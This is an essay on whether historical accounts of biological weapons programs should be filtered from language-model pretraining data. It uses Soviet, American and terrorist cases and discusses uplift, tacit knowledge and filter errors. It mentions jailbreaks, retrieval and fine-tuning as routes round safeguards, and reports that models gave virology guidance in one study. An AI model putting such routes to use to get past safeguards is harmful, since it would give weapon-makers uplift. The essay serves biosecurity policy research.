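# Historical accounts of biological weapons programs and attacks as training text for language models

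## Filtering training text and the kinds of historical account

Biological weapons are pathogens or toxins released deliberately to sicken or kill people, animals or plants. Several states developed them in the twentieth century. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly continued its program. A few small groups and individuals have since tried to use such weapons. A large literature covers these events, including news reports, memoirs by former weapons scientists, court records, official inquiries and scholarly histories. Much of it is online, and companies train large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on text gathered from across the internet. A given model's training text probably includes some of this literature, but outsiders can't say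 how much because developers publish little about what they collect.

Accounts of this kind might help somebody build a biological weapon once a model has learned from them, or they might mainly inform. Whether developers should remove them from the training text is a separate question. An account that offers a weapon-maker slight help might still be worth keeping because historians and arms-control officials need it, and crude filtering software might remove accounts that offer no help at all.

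### How a model comes to know things

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers have the model predict each next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, in an enormous collection of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the same mistake slightly less likely. This first and largest stage of training is called *pretraining*. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The finished model contains only the adjusted weights, not a stored copy of the text, but the weights preserve enough information for it to explain the causes of the First World War without looking anything up.

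Pretraining gives a model its capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Nobody selects the facts one by one, so a magazine feature on an anthrax investigation enters the training text in the same way as a football report.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the number of times a fact occurred in the training text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers planted invented facts in the training text of small models and then tested the models on them. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and leveled off at around 1,000. Models also forget facts as training continues, and *LMEnt* (2025) identifies when a fact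 first appears in training as another possible influence on recall.

If this pattern holds for writing about biological weapons, models in pretraining should learn the outline of the history better than its details. Thousands of pages repeat the name of a program and the year it closed, while a technical figure from one archival scan may appear once. I put only moderate weight on this inference because the models in the planted-fact test were tiny by current standards, and because small fragments can teach a model more than their size suggests. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from scraps of the language scattered through English pages.

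### What a filter does, and why a developer might want one

A *pretraining filter* removes selected text from the collection before training begins. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic describe one version in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. A *classifier* (a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to some category) rates every document for harmfulness. The developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text.

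Running a classifier over hundreds of millions of documents is expensive, so in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first screened documents with a *blocklist* of words and phrases that tend to occur in the unwanted material. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, roughly nine in ten, pass without further checks. The rest go to a classifier or, in the stricter version of the filter, are removed without being classified.

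The usual alternative is to leave the training text alone and teach the finished model to refuse. Developers do this in a later stage, post-training, by training the model further on examples of good behaviour (*fine-tuning*). But the model still has the knowledge, and a user may extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal. Researchers have also tried to erase specific knowledge from finished models, but Chen and colleagues note that these methods struggle to remove all of it without damaging something else. A companion article to the O'Brien study, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, starts from the intuition that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be of much help if it never learned the dangerous material.

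For a company that keeps its model on its own servers, filtering training text is one of several protections. The company can also screen questions and answers, ban accounts and patch faults as they are found. The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, can't do any of this because users run the model on their own machines. Users can also remove the model's refusals with a modest amount of fine-tuning, and the developer can't recall the model because copies persist after the original download page closes. What the model learned in pretraining is therefore one of the few things the developer still controls on the day of release.

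Filtering does not keep a model ignorant permanently, either. O'Brien and colleagues found their filtered models more than ten times as resistant to hostile retraining as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. But EleutherAI itself reports that the filtered models improved on hazardous-biology questions when the team retrained them on relevant papers, though they stayed below the unfiltered model. Stephen Casper, one of O'Brien's colleagues, therefore made too strong a claim when he said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", as quoted in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. A filtered model can also use dangerous text that somebody gives it, so *retrieval* (giving a model documents to read when it answers) is a way round the filter.

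Lee, Han and Yun (2026) object to filtering itself in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They argue that it permanently destroys material with legitimate uses, and that a model refuses more precisely when it has been trained on the material it should refuse. They propose keeping hazardous sentences in the training text and marking them with a special token. But their method assumes that the developer holds the weights and controls the software around them, so it offers little to a developer who plans to release the weights.

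### Help, skill and error

Whether a text is dangerous depends on its *uplift*, which is how much it increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do with other available sources. The same text can give more uplift to someone who has fewer other sources. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have access to an AI model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers mostly use harmless stand-in tasks because a realistic test could break national security law or an international treaty.

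*Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that people can write down, such as the sequence of stitches in a knitting pattern. *Tacit knowledge* is skill and judgement that people gain by practice or by working beside others, and that words convey only in part. Keeping an even tension in the yarn takes tacit knowledge, so a beginner who follows every instruction in a pattern can still knit a lopsided sleeve. Tacit knowledge therefore limits both how much a historical account can reveal and how much filtering it out can prevent.

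*Operational detail* is specific technical information that would help someone make or use a biological weapon. For comparison, a newspaper report that thieves entered a jeweller's through the back door at night and took forty watches doesn't make readers better at burglary, but a description of how to defeat that particular lock could.

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. It can remove a harmless text (a *false positive*), as when a spam filter catches a wedding invitation, or keep a harmful one (a *false negative*), as when it lets through a fake message from the bank. Reducing one kind tends to increase the other. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter so that fewer harmful texts would get through, which is reasonable for a safety experiment, though it also removes more harmless writing on neighbouring subjects.

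### The kinds of historical account

A *historical account* here is a text written mainly to record or analyse a past weapons program, attack or attempt. How much operational detail it can contain depends largely on its intended readers.

News reports cover what happened, who suffered and what the authorities are doing about it. Reporters work fast and seldom know operational details, so their reports contain little of that information. Long investigative pieces can contain more if a source with technical training talks.

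Encyclopedia articles introduce a subject to new readers. They give names, dates, organisations and casualty figures, and any technical detail comes second-hand from published work. Their footnotes may lead a reader to more detailed documents, but a model trained on the article alone gets only the titles of those documents.

Memoirs are harder to generalise about. A former weapons scientist may write to warn the public, to settle scores or to justify a career, and a long book mostly about institute politics can include a paragraph of technical detail. Editors and, in some countries, government reviewers may catch such a paragraph. Memoirists also misremember and exaggerate, so a technical claim in a memoir may be wrong.

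A scholarly history tries to explain why a government started a program, what its leaders believed about their enemies, and why the program ended. The historian may have read highly technical files, but rarely needs to include laboratory details to explain causes and has good reason to leave them out. The book therefore contains a low to moderate amount of technical detail, concentrated in a few passages of a long text.

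A court judgment has to establish who did what and whether it broke the law. This requires evidence of intent and acts, sometimes including forensic science. The judge normally summarises the science, and the details stay in exhibits and expert testimony, which a court can seal.

An official inquiry looks for institutional failures and recommends changes. Its report concentrates on missed warnings, oversight, security and emergency response. If the scientific evidence is disputed, the inquiry may examine it closely, and the report can then be as technical as anything in this group except the declassified papers. Governments commonly review these reports before publishing them.

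The *declassified technical report* differs from the other types in its purpose. Its author wrote it to give operational detail to colleagues who had to carry out the work. Historians came to read it only later, and strictly speaking it is a source for historical accounts rather than an account itself. Officials withhold what they consider sensitive before they release such a report, but they may have made that judgement decades ago, with other readers in mind. If any type on this list gives uplift, it is most likely this one, but the argument for removing it does not apply to a history that cites it.

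These tendencies have exceptions. A careless memoir can contain more hazardous detail than a heavily redacted report, so a developer who filtered only by type of account would remove some harmless texts and keep some hazardous ones.

### Why software confuses them

A text about a weapon can share most of its vocabulary with a text that helps someone make one. For example, a parliamentary report on laboratory security and a laboratory's working papers will both mention pathogens, staff, containment and accidents. They differ in what a reader could do after reading them, and no list of words captures that. The O'Brien filters removed an encyclopedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament, apparently because it mentioned the pandemic that cut the tournament short.

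A classifier uses more context than a blocklist, but what it flags as dangerous depends on the examples its makers train it on. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs mainly to distinguish two sorts of biology paper, and also included general text for contrast. A narrative history of a weapons program resembles neither sort of paper, so it's hard to predict how the classifier would label it.

Even within biology, the two categories overlap. Lee and colleagues recorded the internal state of a 14-billion-parameter model just before it answered questions from two sets, one on hazardous biology and one from an ordinary virology exam. When they plotted the states in two dimensions, 43% of the ordinary questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. That figure can't be applied to histories, since it comes from exam questions. The overlap may be worse for histories, because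 they use alarming words so freely. One method that Chen and colleagues tried scores a document by how densely the names of dangerous things occur in it. A popular book on bioterrorism would probably outscore a dry technical paper, despite containing far less that would help someone make a weapon.

Long accounts are also harder to filter. Rathi and Radford point out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that works on whole documents must either remove harmless text or keep the unwanted passages. They propose filtering individual tokens instead. If a four-hundred-page history has one technical page, this could remove that page and keep the rest of the book in the training data.

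### Four cases

General arguments about "historical accounts" are of limited use because the cases differ in what their records could teach. The Soviet program, the largest known, ran in secret for two decades after the 1972 convention. It is a test case for how much of a weapons scientist's skill text can convey. The United States had an offensive program from the Second World War until President Nixon ended it in 1969. Its record is unusually open, which makes it a test case for how much one more text adds to what is already public. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, failed with biological weapons in the early 1990s before it killed commuters on the Tokyo subway with a chemical one. Its history bears on whether accounts of failure help the next attempt. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and drew extensive press coverage, so they bear on whether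 accounts prompt imitation.

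## Instructions and practical skill: the Soviet program

The Soviet Union worked on biological weapons from the 1920s into the 1990s, and its largest effort came after it promised to stop by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In April 1974 it founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian agency for the biomedical industry. Biopreparat employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people and ran research institutes, pilot plants and factories that could serve civilian or military purposes. According to CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, it also managed a top secret program, code-named Ferment, to apply genetic engineering to pathogens. The Ministry of Defence kept its own facilities. The Soviet program violated the convention from 1975, and Carus (2014), in *Book Review The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, suggests that this may have been the most serious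 arms-control failure of the Cold War.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet program from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist in the program, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a program ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) recounts how the Soviet leadership debated the cover-up while Britain and the United States protested. The National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, has published a translation of the memo on the subject that Politburo member Lev Zaikov sent to Mikhail Gorbachev on 15 May 1990. In 1992 Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov (later known as Ken Alibek), the program's second-ranking scientist, defected to the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

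### Where the history comes from

Russian officials admitted to the program for a few years under President Yeltsin and then denied it again, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The archives are closed, outsiders can't visit the most important sites, and Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the offensive work. Historians therefore depend heavily on former participants' accounts. Ludgate (2012), in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, notes that primary sources are few and often flawed.

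Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, is more reliable on the program's management, which he knew from running the Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan, than on events he did not witness. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, a member of the team that investigated the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk wrote that Alibek's account of it came from rumour and a conversation with a colleague. Alibek also came to have a commercial interest in the threat. When the Los Angeles Times (2007) examined his public statements and business dealings, he was raising money for a drug factory and hoped to sell its products to the American government's emergency stockpile. Claims in the memoir that nobody else supports deserve caution, although his commercial interest does not make the memoir false.

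Robert Pollack, a biologist at Columbia, said in the university's *The demon in the freezer?* that it made him uneasy when someone left a weapons establishment and wrote a book. He hoped he would keep quiet if he knew such things.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the standard history with Jens Kuhn in 2012. It is more dependable because they could compare witnesses with one another and with documents. Over about ten years they interviewed around a dozen former Soviet scientists, and they used Central Committee papers and declassified British and American records. The interviews gave them far more than the declassified records did, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also dispute some earlier claims, such as the claim that the Soviet Union put a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles into service.

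Carus nevertheless finds large gaps in the book, which has nothing on the laboratories that served the intelligence services or on the Ministry of Agriculture's program. For some projects, its authors could learn only the code names. Carus thinks one of the biggest gaps concerns the weapons themselves and how the Soviet military meant to use them. So a book of more than 900 pages, by specialists who spent a decade talking to the people involved, omits much that a weapon-maker would want to know because its authors never found it out.

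Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, studied a narrower question, why weapons programs with money, equipment and trained scientists so often disappointed their sponsors. She did more than a decade of research, including two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, and interviewed participants in the Soviet and American programs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) gave a first answer in an article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, and published a book of the same name in 2014. Interviews suit her subject because little practical skill gets written down. But scientists looking back after decades have some motive to believe that the work couldn't have gone ahead without them. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, an exchange between her and other scholars, praise her evidence highly and note that she also used unpublished archives.

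### Five years at Stepnogorsk

Her central example is a transfer between two Soviet sites. An institute in Russia had designed an anthrax weapon, and it sent extensive protocols and samples to the Stepnogorsk plant, which was supposed to produce it. The plant's staff belonged to the same state program as the designers, but they could not produce the weapon using the protocols and samples.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, reports that the gaps in the staff's knowledge closed only when a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years. The whole effort lasted five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. She writes that the plant producing a Soviet smallpox weapon had the same difficulty, because it could not use the documents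 it had without the designers on site.

The staff at Stepnogorsk had nearly everything that a reader of historical accounts lacks, including the designers' own instructions, samples, an industrial plant and the support of a superpower. If they could not work from text alone, such a reader should do far worse.

But missing skill accounts for only part of the five years. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, it took three of them to adapt the process to local conditions, and some of that must have been the trial and error that any new factory goes through. Bad management probably added to the delay, and a better-run organisation might have finished sooner with the same documents. In Eden and colleagues, she writes that the KGB, the Communist Party and the trade unions had representatives in every facility, and that advances at one facility did not spread to the others.

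Her dates are also slightly inconsistent. In that exchange she said the production process was completed in the early 1980s, but the plant dates from 1982, so five years of work there would have lasted until about 1987. The case is good evidence that protocols and samples were not enough, but it is little help in estimating how much time better instructions would have saved.

### What the visitors brought with them

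Tacit knowledge, which documents leave out, comes in several forms, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a weapons program needs all of them. *Personal* knowledge is what one individual has learned over years of practice. Some of it is unconscious, so a scientist may not realise that a small habit is essential to the result. A colleague who works alongside the scientist for long enough can pick up the habit, often without either of them noticing.

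*Communal* knowledge is spread across a team, so each member leaves with only part of it when the team breaks up. This may be why the Russian institute sent a group to Stepnogorsk, though nobody has shown that a single expert would have failed. *Organisational* knowledge is how an institution works: its habits of reasoning, how it divides tasks, and whether people who run into a problem can talk to those who have already solved it.

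Such knowledge can disappear even from a rich and experienced organisation. Alex Spelling, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, recalls that in the early 2000s the American government struggled to reproduce a foam for its Trident missile warheads. Specialists had retired, and costs rose while their successors tried to recover the skill.

Scientists write laboratory protocols for others to follow, but even these describe the work incompletely. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes in her book that a protocol usually reaches a second laboratory along with a researcher who can demonstrate it. Its users then make changes, which they rarely write down.

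### From insufficient text to harmless histories

These findings suggest an argument for leaving historical accounts in the training data:

1. Making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge.
2. Text carries only explicit knowledge.
3. A history carries less of the explicit knowledge that a weapon-maker needs than a protocol does.
4. So a history gives a weapon-maker little uplift.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, writing about threat assessment and arms control rather than training data, provides evidence that tacit knowledge is necessary and that text has limits. Her evidence shows that text is not sufficient, but uplift is about how much difference text makes. The protocols at Stepnogorsk were insufficient, but the plant would hardly have been quicker without them. A document can supply a small share of what a project needs and still save it a year. An argument based on tacit knowledge alone would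 justify including protocols as well as histories in training data, which few people would want. The case for including histories therefore has to depend largely on how they differ from protocols.

### Skill without a teacher

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the premise that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge. They wrote the paper for RAND, an American policy research institute, and think this premise makes safety assessments of AI models falsely reassuring. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out a bombing in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, learned what he needed from the internet and made the explosive himself. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia summary of the paper, they give him a chapter. They consider his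 chemistry more complex than the laboratory manipulation of animal viruses.

Breivik's case is hard to reconcile with the belief that a lone amateur can't complete a long technical project, since he went from the first idea to the attack. But according to the same summary, his own notes describe much more than following instructions. He had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems, so he was acquiring skill by practice. Because he had no teacher, his case counts against the idea that such skill passes only from person to person, but it doesn't show that he succeeded without the skill.

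Breivik is also an unrepresentative case. His methods attracted study because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up leave much less evidence. His work was also in chemistry, and Carus points out that microorganisms are less tractable than atoms and that living things can gain or lose properties unexpectedly. Experience with explosives may therefore be a poor guide to how far an amateur would get in biology.

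In their other argument, Brent and McKelvey treat tacit knowledge as knowledge that a technical project needs but that people can't easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once somebody articulates it. They divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and consider whether a language model could explain each one. They then held dialogues with three models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that the models gave accurate guidance on a virology task they had chosen as a test.

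An earlier draft, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), states that safety assessments wrongly assume that weapons development requires tacit knowledge. The Belfer Center at Harvard similarly warns that language models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience. The models in the test are now about two years old, so any guidance from current models is probably better.

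Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2026 article answers arguments of this kind. She accepts that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, typically when scientists work side by side and talk directly. In her view, analysts who define all tacit knowledge as laboratory tips of this sort leave out unconscious habits and knowledge held by a team or an institution rather than by any one person.

She also doubts that a beginner could use the advice. Someone without a background in the field can't tell whether a model's answer is right, and she cites recent experiments in which AI-written protocols contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Even correct instructions would not be enough, because they are explicit knowledge and the reader would still have to acquire the skill. Turning a pathogen into a weapon also involves later stages that each need different expertise, so guidance on one laboratory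 task, like the one in Brent and McKelvey's test, covers a small part of the work.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If tacit knowledge means whatever people can't put into words, then by definition text can't convey it, but that doesn't show how much is left over once somebody has written down everything they can. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition is broader, so almost any failure could count as a sign that some form of tacit knowledge was missing, which would make her position hard to refute. Researchers can measure how far a beginner gets in the lab with good text and how long it takes, and trials of people using AI test this more directly than the history of a Soviet factory does.

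The outcome matters less for historical accounts than one might expect. Brent and McKelvey are concerned with guidance on how to do each step and what to do when it goes wrong. If they are right, developers have a stronger reason to remove protocols and technical manuals from training data, and to look out for the occasional memoir that reproduces a passage from one. A history of Biopreparat that covers its founding, its rivalries with other agencies and the diplomacy over the treaty contains no such guidance, so it would be of little use to a weapon-maker even if every laboratory skill could be put into words.

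However, neither Brent and McKelvey nor Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tested a historical account. The claim that histories contain less practical instruction than protocols rests on what the books contain, and Carus's review is reassuring about only one of them.

A history could also indirectly help someone trying to buy the skill, by naming the institutes and people who had it and could teach it. This was a more serious concern in the 1990s, when the American government funded civilian research at Stepnogorsk. The concern should fade as that generation of scientists dies.

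### A small group with other aims

In her 2012 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that smaller programs, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, met the same organisational obstacles as the large ones. In some ways a small group is worse off than Stepnogorsk was. It has fewer specialists and will get no visits from the designers of an earlier weapon. Because it has to hide, it also restricts who knows what, so its members learn less from each other.

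Philip Egert, writing in Eden and colleagues, added that many armed groups can't count on several years of uninterrupted electricity. He also thought they would compare a slow, uncertain project with a conventional attack they could carry out on a chosen date. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agreed that both points deserved study, but said power shortages were common in the Soviet Union too. She conceded that Aum, the only terrorist group in her book, was more like a state than most such groups because of its resources and stability.

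On the other hand, a small group may not need weapons that it can produce in bulk and fit into military plans, as the Soviet military did. Jacques Hymans, another of the reviewers, complained that the book never clearly defines success, and suggested that indiscriminate killing might be easier to achieve than a weapon that satisfies an army. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote had defined a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties, as opposed to highly localised contamination.

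Under this definition, the South African program was a failure, although Hymans points out that it did what its sponsors mainly wanted, which was to supply death squads with weapons for assassination. The definition also excludes the 1984 attack in which followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, a religious leader in Oregon, deliberately caused an outbreak of food poisoning. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley left that attack out of her book because it was crude and local.

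The Soviet evidence is therefore strongest against the fear that someone could use text alone to build a weapon that kills on a large scale. It is much less relevant to a group that would settle for a few victims, because such a group needs less skill and the limits of text hold it back less. Even then, a history of Biopreparat seems unlikely to help, because it describes an industrial program too large for any small group to attempt.

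The program's dysfunction makes it even harder to generalise from. In its last two decades it failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents, despite enormous spending. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist who also took part in the exchange, thinks this failure is a poor test of whether such weapons are possible, since the organisation had so many other problems. He also mischievously suggested that, if the weapons are so difficult to make, perhaps governments should let their enemies waste money on them instead of discouraging them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that biological weapons are very difficult to make but not unfeasible, and that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another."

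## What text adds to what is already public: the former American program

The former American program left a far more open record than the Soviet one. For years the government sold some of the program's technical reports to the public, and in 2002 it tried to take them back. One argument against filtering such material out of training data is that anyone can already find it. The American record is a good test of that argument because it contains both famous texts and texts that hardly anyone has opened.

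### From Camp Detrick to the convention

In 1941 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess whether biological warfare was feasible. President Roosevelt ordered a program in spring 1943, and the Army's Chemical Corps ran its laboratories and pilot plants at Camp Detrick in Maryland. Research continued after the war, and the United States built a large stockpile.

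Presidents seem to have paid the program little attention. Richard Nixon, who sat on the National Security Council for eight years as Eisenhower's vice-president, recalled that its members treated the subject as taboo. As president he ordered a review in May 1969. On 25 November he announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons that kill or incapacitate and limit its biological work to defence, such as immunisation.

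Nixon renounced biological weapons mainly because he considered their effects "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable" (*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969). He warned of global epidemics and harm to future generations. He also hoped the decision would make any nation less likely to use such weapons, and spoke of setting an example. He promised only not to use chemical weapons first.

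According to the State Department, the administration also meant the announcement to make it easier for the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 agreement against using chemical and biological weapons in war. Nixon backed a British draft treaty on biological weapons as well, which until then only Canada had supported. The Biological Weapons Convention followed. Governments began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975 as the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It now has 189 parties.

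### Four kinds of record

Congressional hearings and debates are the most public part of the record. Members of Congress ask officials about cost, safety and law, and they put outside papers into the record. For example, in February 1970 the *Congressional Record* reprinted a paper on what the policy on toxins should be, which had circulated privately the month before, according to the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, a Harvard collection. Toxins are poisons made by living things, and Nixon's announcement had not mentioned them.

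Official histories came later and are more orderly. The Army wrote one about its part in the program, and the National Security Archive made it available in 2001. An institution writing its own history has reasons to present itself well, but it can use files outsiders can't see.

Policy papers record the argument inside the government. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* includes a letter in which the American representative at the United Nations warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the American position remained unsettled. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), a formerly top-secret order from the day of the announcement, contains Nixon's decisions. Its first item retires the joint term "chemical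 and biological warfare". Officials cared about that wording because the president had just adopted different policies for the two kinds of weapon, but it would not help anyone make either.

The fourth kind is declassified technical reports, which government scientists wrote between 1943 and 1969 about the program's research and production. Federal agencies later sold them to historians and others.

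A historian might cite a policy paper and a technical report on the same page, and a filter based on subject would probably catch both. But the policy paper helped officials choose between options and can show readers today why they chose as they did, while the technical report helped colleagues carry out the work. A developer could remove every technical report and still train a model on a full account of Nixon's decision, because the reports have little to do with why he made it.

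George Smith, a microbiologist who wrote a newsletter on security policy, cautioned in 2002 that nobody could tell whether the program's reports were sensitive from their titles alone, however inflammatory. He thought people with practical experience of the work would judge best. A developer who filtered training text by title or catalogue entry would be making the judgement he warned against.

### The withdrawal of 2002

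After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, the George W. Bush administration removed much information about weapons and national vulnerabilities from government websites but kept selling the old reports. On 13 January 2002, the New York Times reported that hundreds of declassified documents on sale amounted to "cookbooks" for biological weapons. The Associated Press' *Germ documents debated* (2002) reports that Harry Dangerfield, a retired Army colonel, told the Times he would ask the military to reclassify more than 200 of them. The Independent reported that scientists and military experts were lobbying the White House to restore secrecy. John Marburger, director of the White House science office, said the administration would probably act, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Bush might limit distribution of germ weapons information* (2002).

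An order that President Clinton had signed in 1995 barred officials from reclassifying information once the government had officially released it. They could still stop selling reports, and late in January they began to do so without announcing it. Researchers found out when they tried to order reports and couldn't.

By 14 February the government had withdrawn 6,619 documents, and a Commerce Department spokeswoman expected the number to rise. Broad (2002) reported in the New York Times article *U.S. Tightening Rules on Keeping Scientific Secrets* that they dealt mainly with the production of germ and chemical weapons. Some were modern reports that officials had previously judged to contain nothing secret. The total was more than thirty times the number Dangerfield wanted reclassified. Although he was concerned only with biological weapons, the difference suggests that officials withdrew documents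 before sorting them and planned to sort them later.

Few of the critics defended selling instructions. Ronald Atlas, president-elect of the American Society for Microbiology, said in January that he didn't think how-to manuals should be available. In February he was sceptical of the recall because he couldn't tell whether the reports had crossed a line or whether the government had removed information that would help science. Robert Rich, who led a federation of biological societies, wanted papers about making weapons of mass destruction withdrawn promptly, but opposed any general review of scientific publications. Steven Garfinkel, who had recently stepped down as head of the government's Information Security Oversight Office, said the recall was large by historical standards and unusual because every document was already public. Tom Ridge, the director of homeland security, thought the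 critics were overreacting and asked them to wait for the new guidelines.

The administration also asked scientific societies to limit what they published. One White House proposal was for journal articles to leave out the experimental details that other laboratories need to repeat the work. Atlas said this would take apart "the whole foundation of science". A similar cut would do much less damage to a history of the program, because historians can check an argument about Nixon's motives against letters and minutes without repeating an experiment. This is a point in favour of filtering histories token by token.

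### What became of the restrictions

R. Paul Ryan, deputy administrator of the Pentagon agency that held the reports, promised that panels of experts would decide whether to release them again or perhaps reclassify them, but he could not say when. It is unclear from public accounts of the policy whether the panels ruled, or how.

The restrictions meanwhile spread to other material. On 19 March 2002 Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, told agencies to re-examine their holdings on weapons of mass destruction, including information they had already declassified or had never classified, and report back within ninety days. *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls* (Knezo, 2004), a report for Congress, describes the accompanying guidance, under which agencies were to weigh the benefits of open scientific exchange against the need for protection in each case.

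The instruction was sensible, but agencies had to apply it using a poorly defined category. Shea (2004) writes in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* that federal policy had been to use classification when the government needed to restrict fundamental research results. Many agencies were now using the looser label "sensitive but unclassified", which no statute defined. Knezo notes that the Navy had already decided that all the unclassified information on its systems was sensitive. A label that covers everything doesn't help anyone decide what to protect, and a classifier trained on such labels wouldn't either.

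Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter *Secrecy News* for the Federation of American Scientists, opposed a "knee-jerk response" when the story broke. He thought the word "cookbook" was misleading because making these weapons takes tacit knowledge. In 2006, in Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, he still thought the word grossly exaggerated the reports' usefulness, but he judged that removing them was "probably prudent". That judgment carries some weight because he spent his career arguing for openness. He objected more to the continuing expansion of controls on unclassified information that followed.

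The Federation of American Scientists reported that in 2009 Ryan, by then administrator of the same agency, opened a password-protected portal that gave authorised users access to restricted but unclassified research without making it public.

### How often reviewers remove the wrong thing

A separate series of withdrawals at the National Archives offers evidence of the reviewers' accuracy. Agencies had removed more than 25,000 records from public access there since 1999. Auditors examined a sample and, according to the National Archives' *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access*, 24% of the sampled records were clearly inappropriate for continued classification and another 12% were questionable. The error rate for weapons reports might have been higher or lower, since the audit covered many kinds of record. Still, these false positives came from agency staff whose job was to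 review records, and software has to make similar judgements about far more documents.

Haste made matters worse in another Archives program, run after the 2001 attacks. Staff removed more than a million pages, in some cases entire boxes without significant review. The official in charge said they lacked the time and didn't always have the expertise, according to History News Network's *1M archived pages removed post-9/11*. Officials also acknowledged withdrawing many records that should be available, The Garden Island reported. A developer filtering hundreds of millions of documents has even less time and expertise, and is similarly tempted to remove documents in bulk without reviewing them.

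Outside scrutiny may have reduced the number of records withdrawn. After the 2006 audit, the National Archives began publishing counts of the records that agencies withdrew for classification, and it listed only one record, a single page long, for the last three months of that year. But agencies may have finished their main withdrawals by then, so the low count can't be attributed entirely to the audit.

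### "Anyone can find it"

Matthew Lesko, who wrote books based on federal information, doubted that the withdrawal could work. "If it's been out there for 40 and 50 years," he asked Broad, "how are they going to stop it?" Applied to training data, the argument is that filtering out text that is already public achieves nothing. The argument has some merit, because a model gives no uplift by repeating text that the person could have read just as easily elsewhere.

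"Public" often means only that nobody forbids access. A person who wants to use a document still has to learn that it exists, get hold of it, understand it, and often combine it with other documents, and each of these steps can take a lot of work.

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is a harmless example. Anyone can read the full text of his remarks online in a few minutes. The Nixon Library's *chemical biological warfare* (2023), a guide to its holdings, lists a box of papers from the President's Personal File about the same statement. Those papers may be just as open in law, but a reader has to know about the guide, pick out the right box and arrange to see its contents, which most people curious about the decision will never do.

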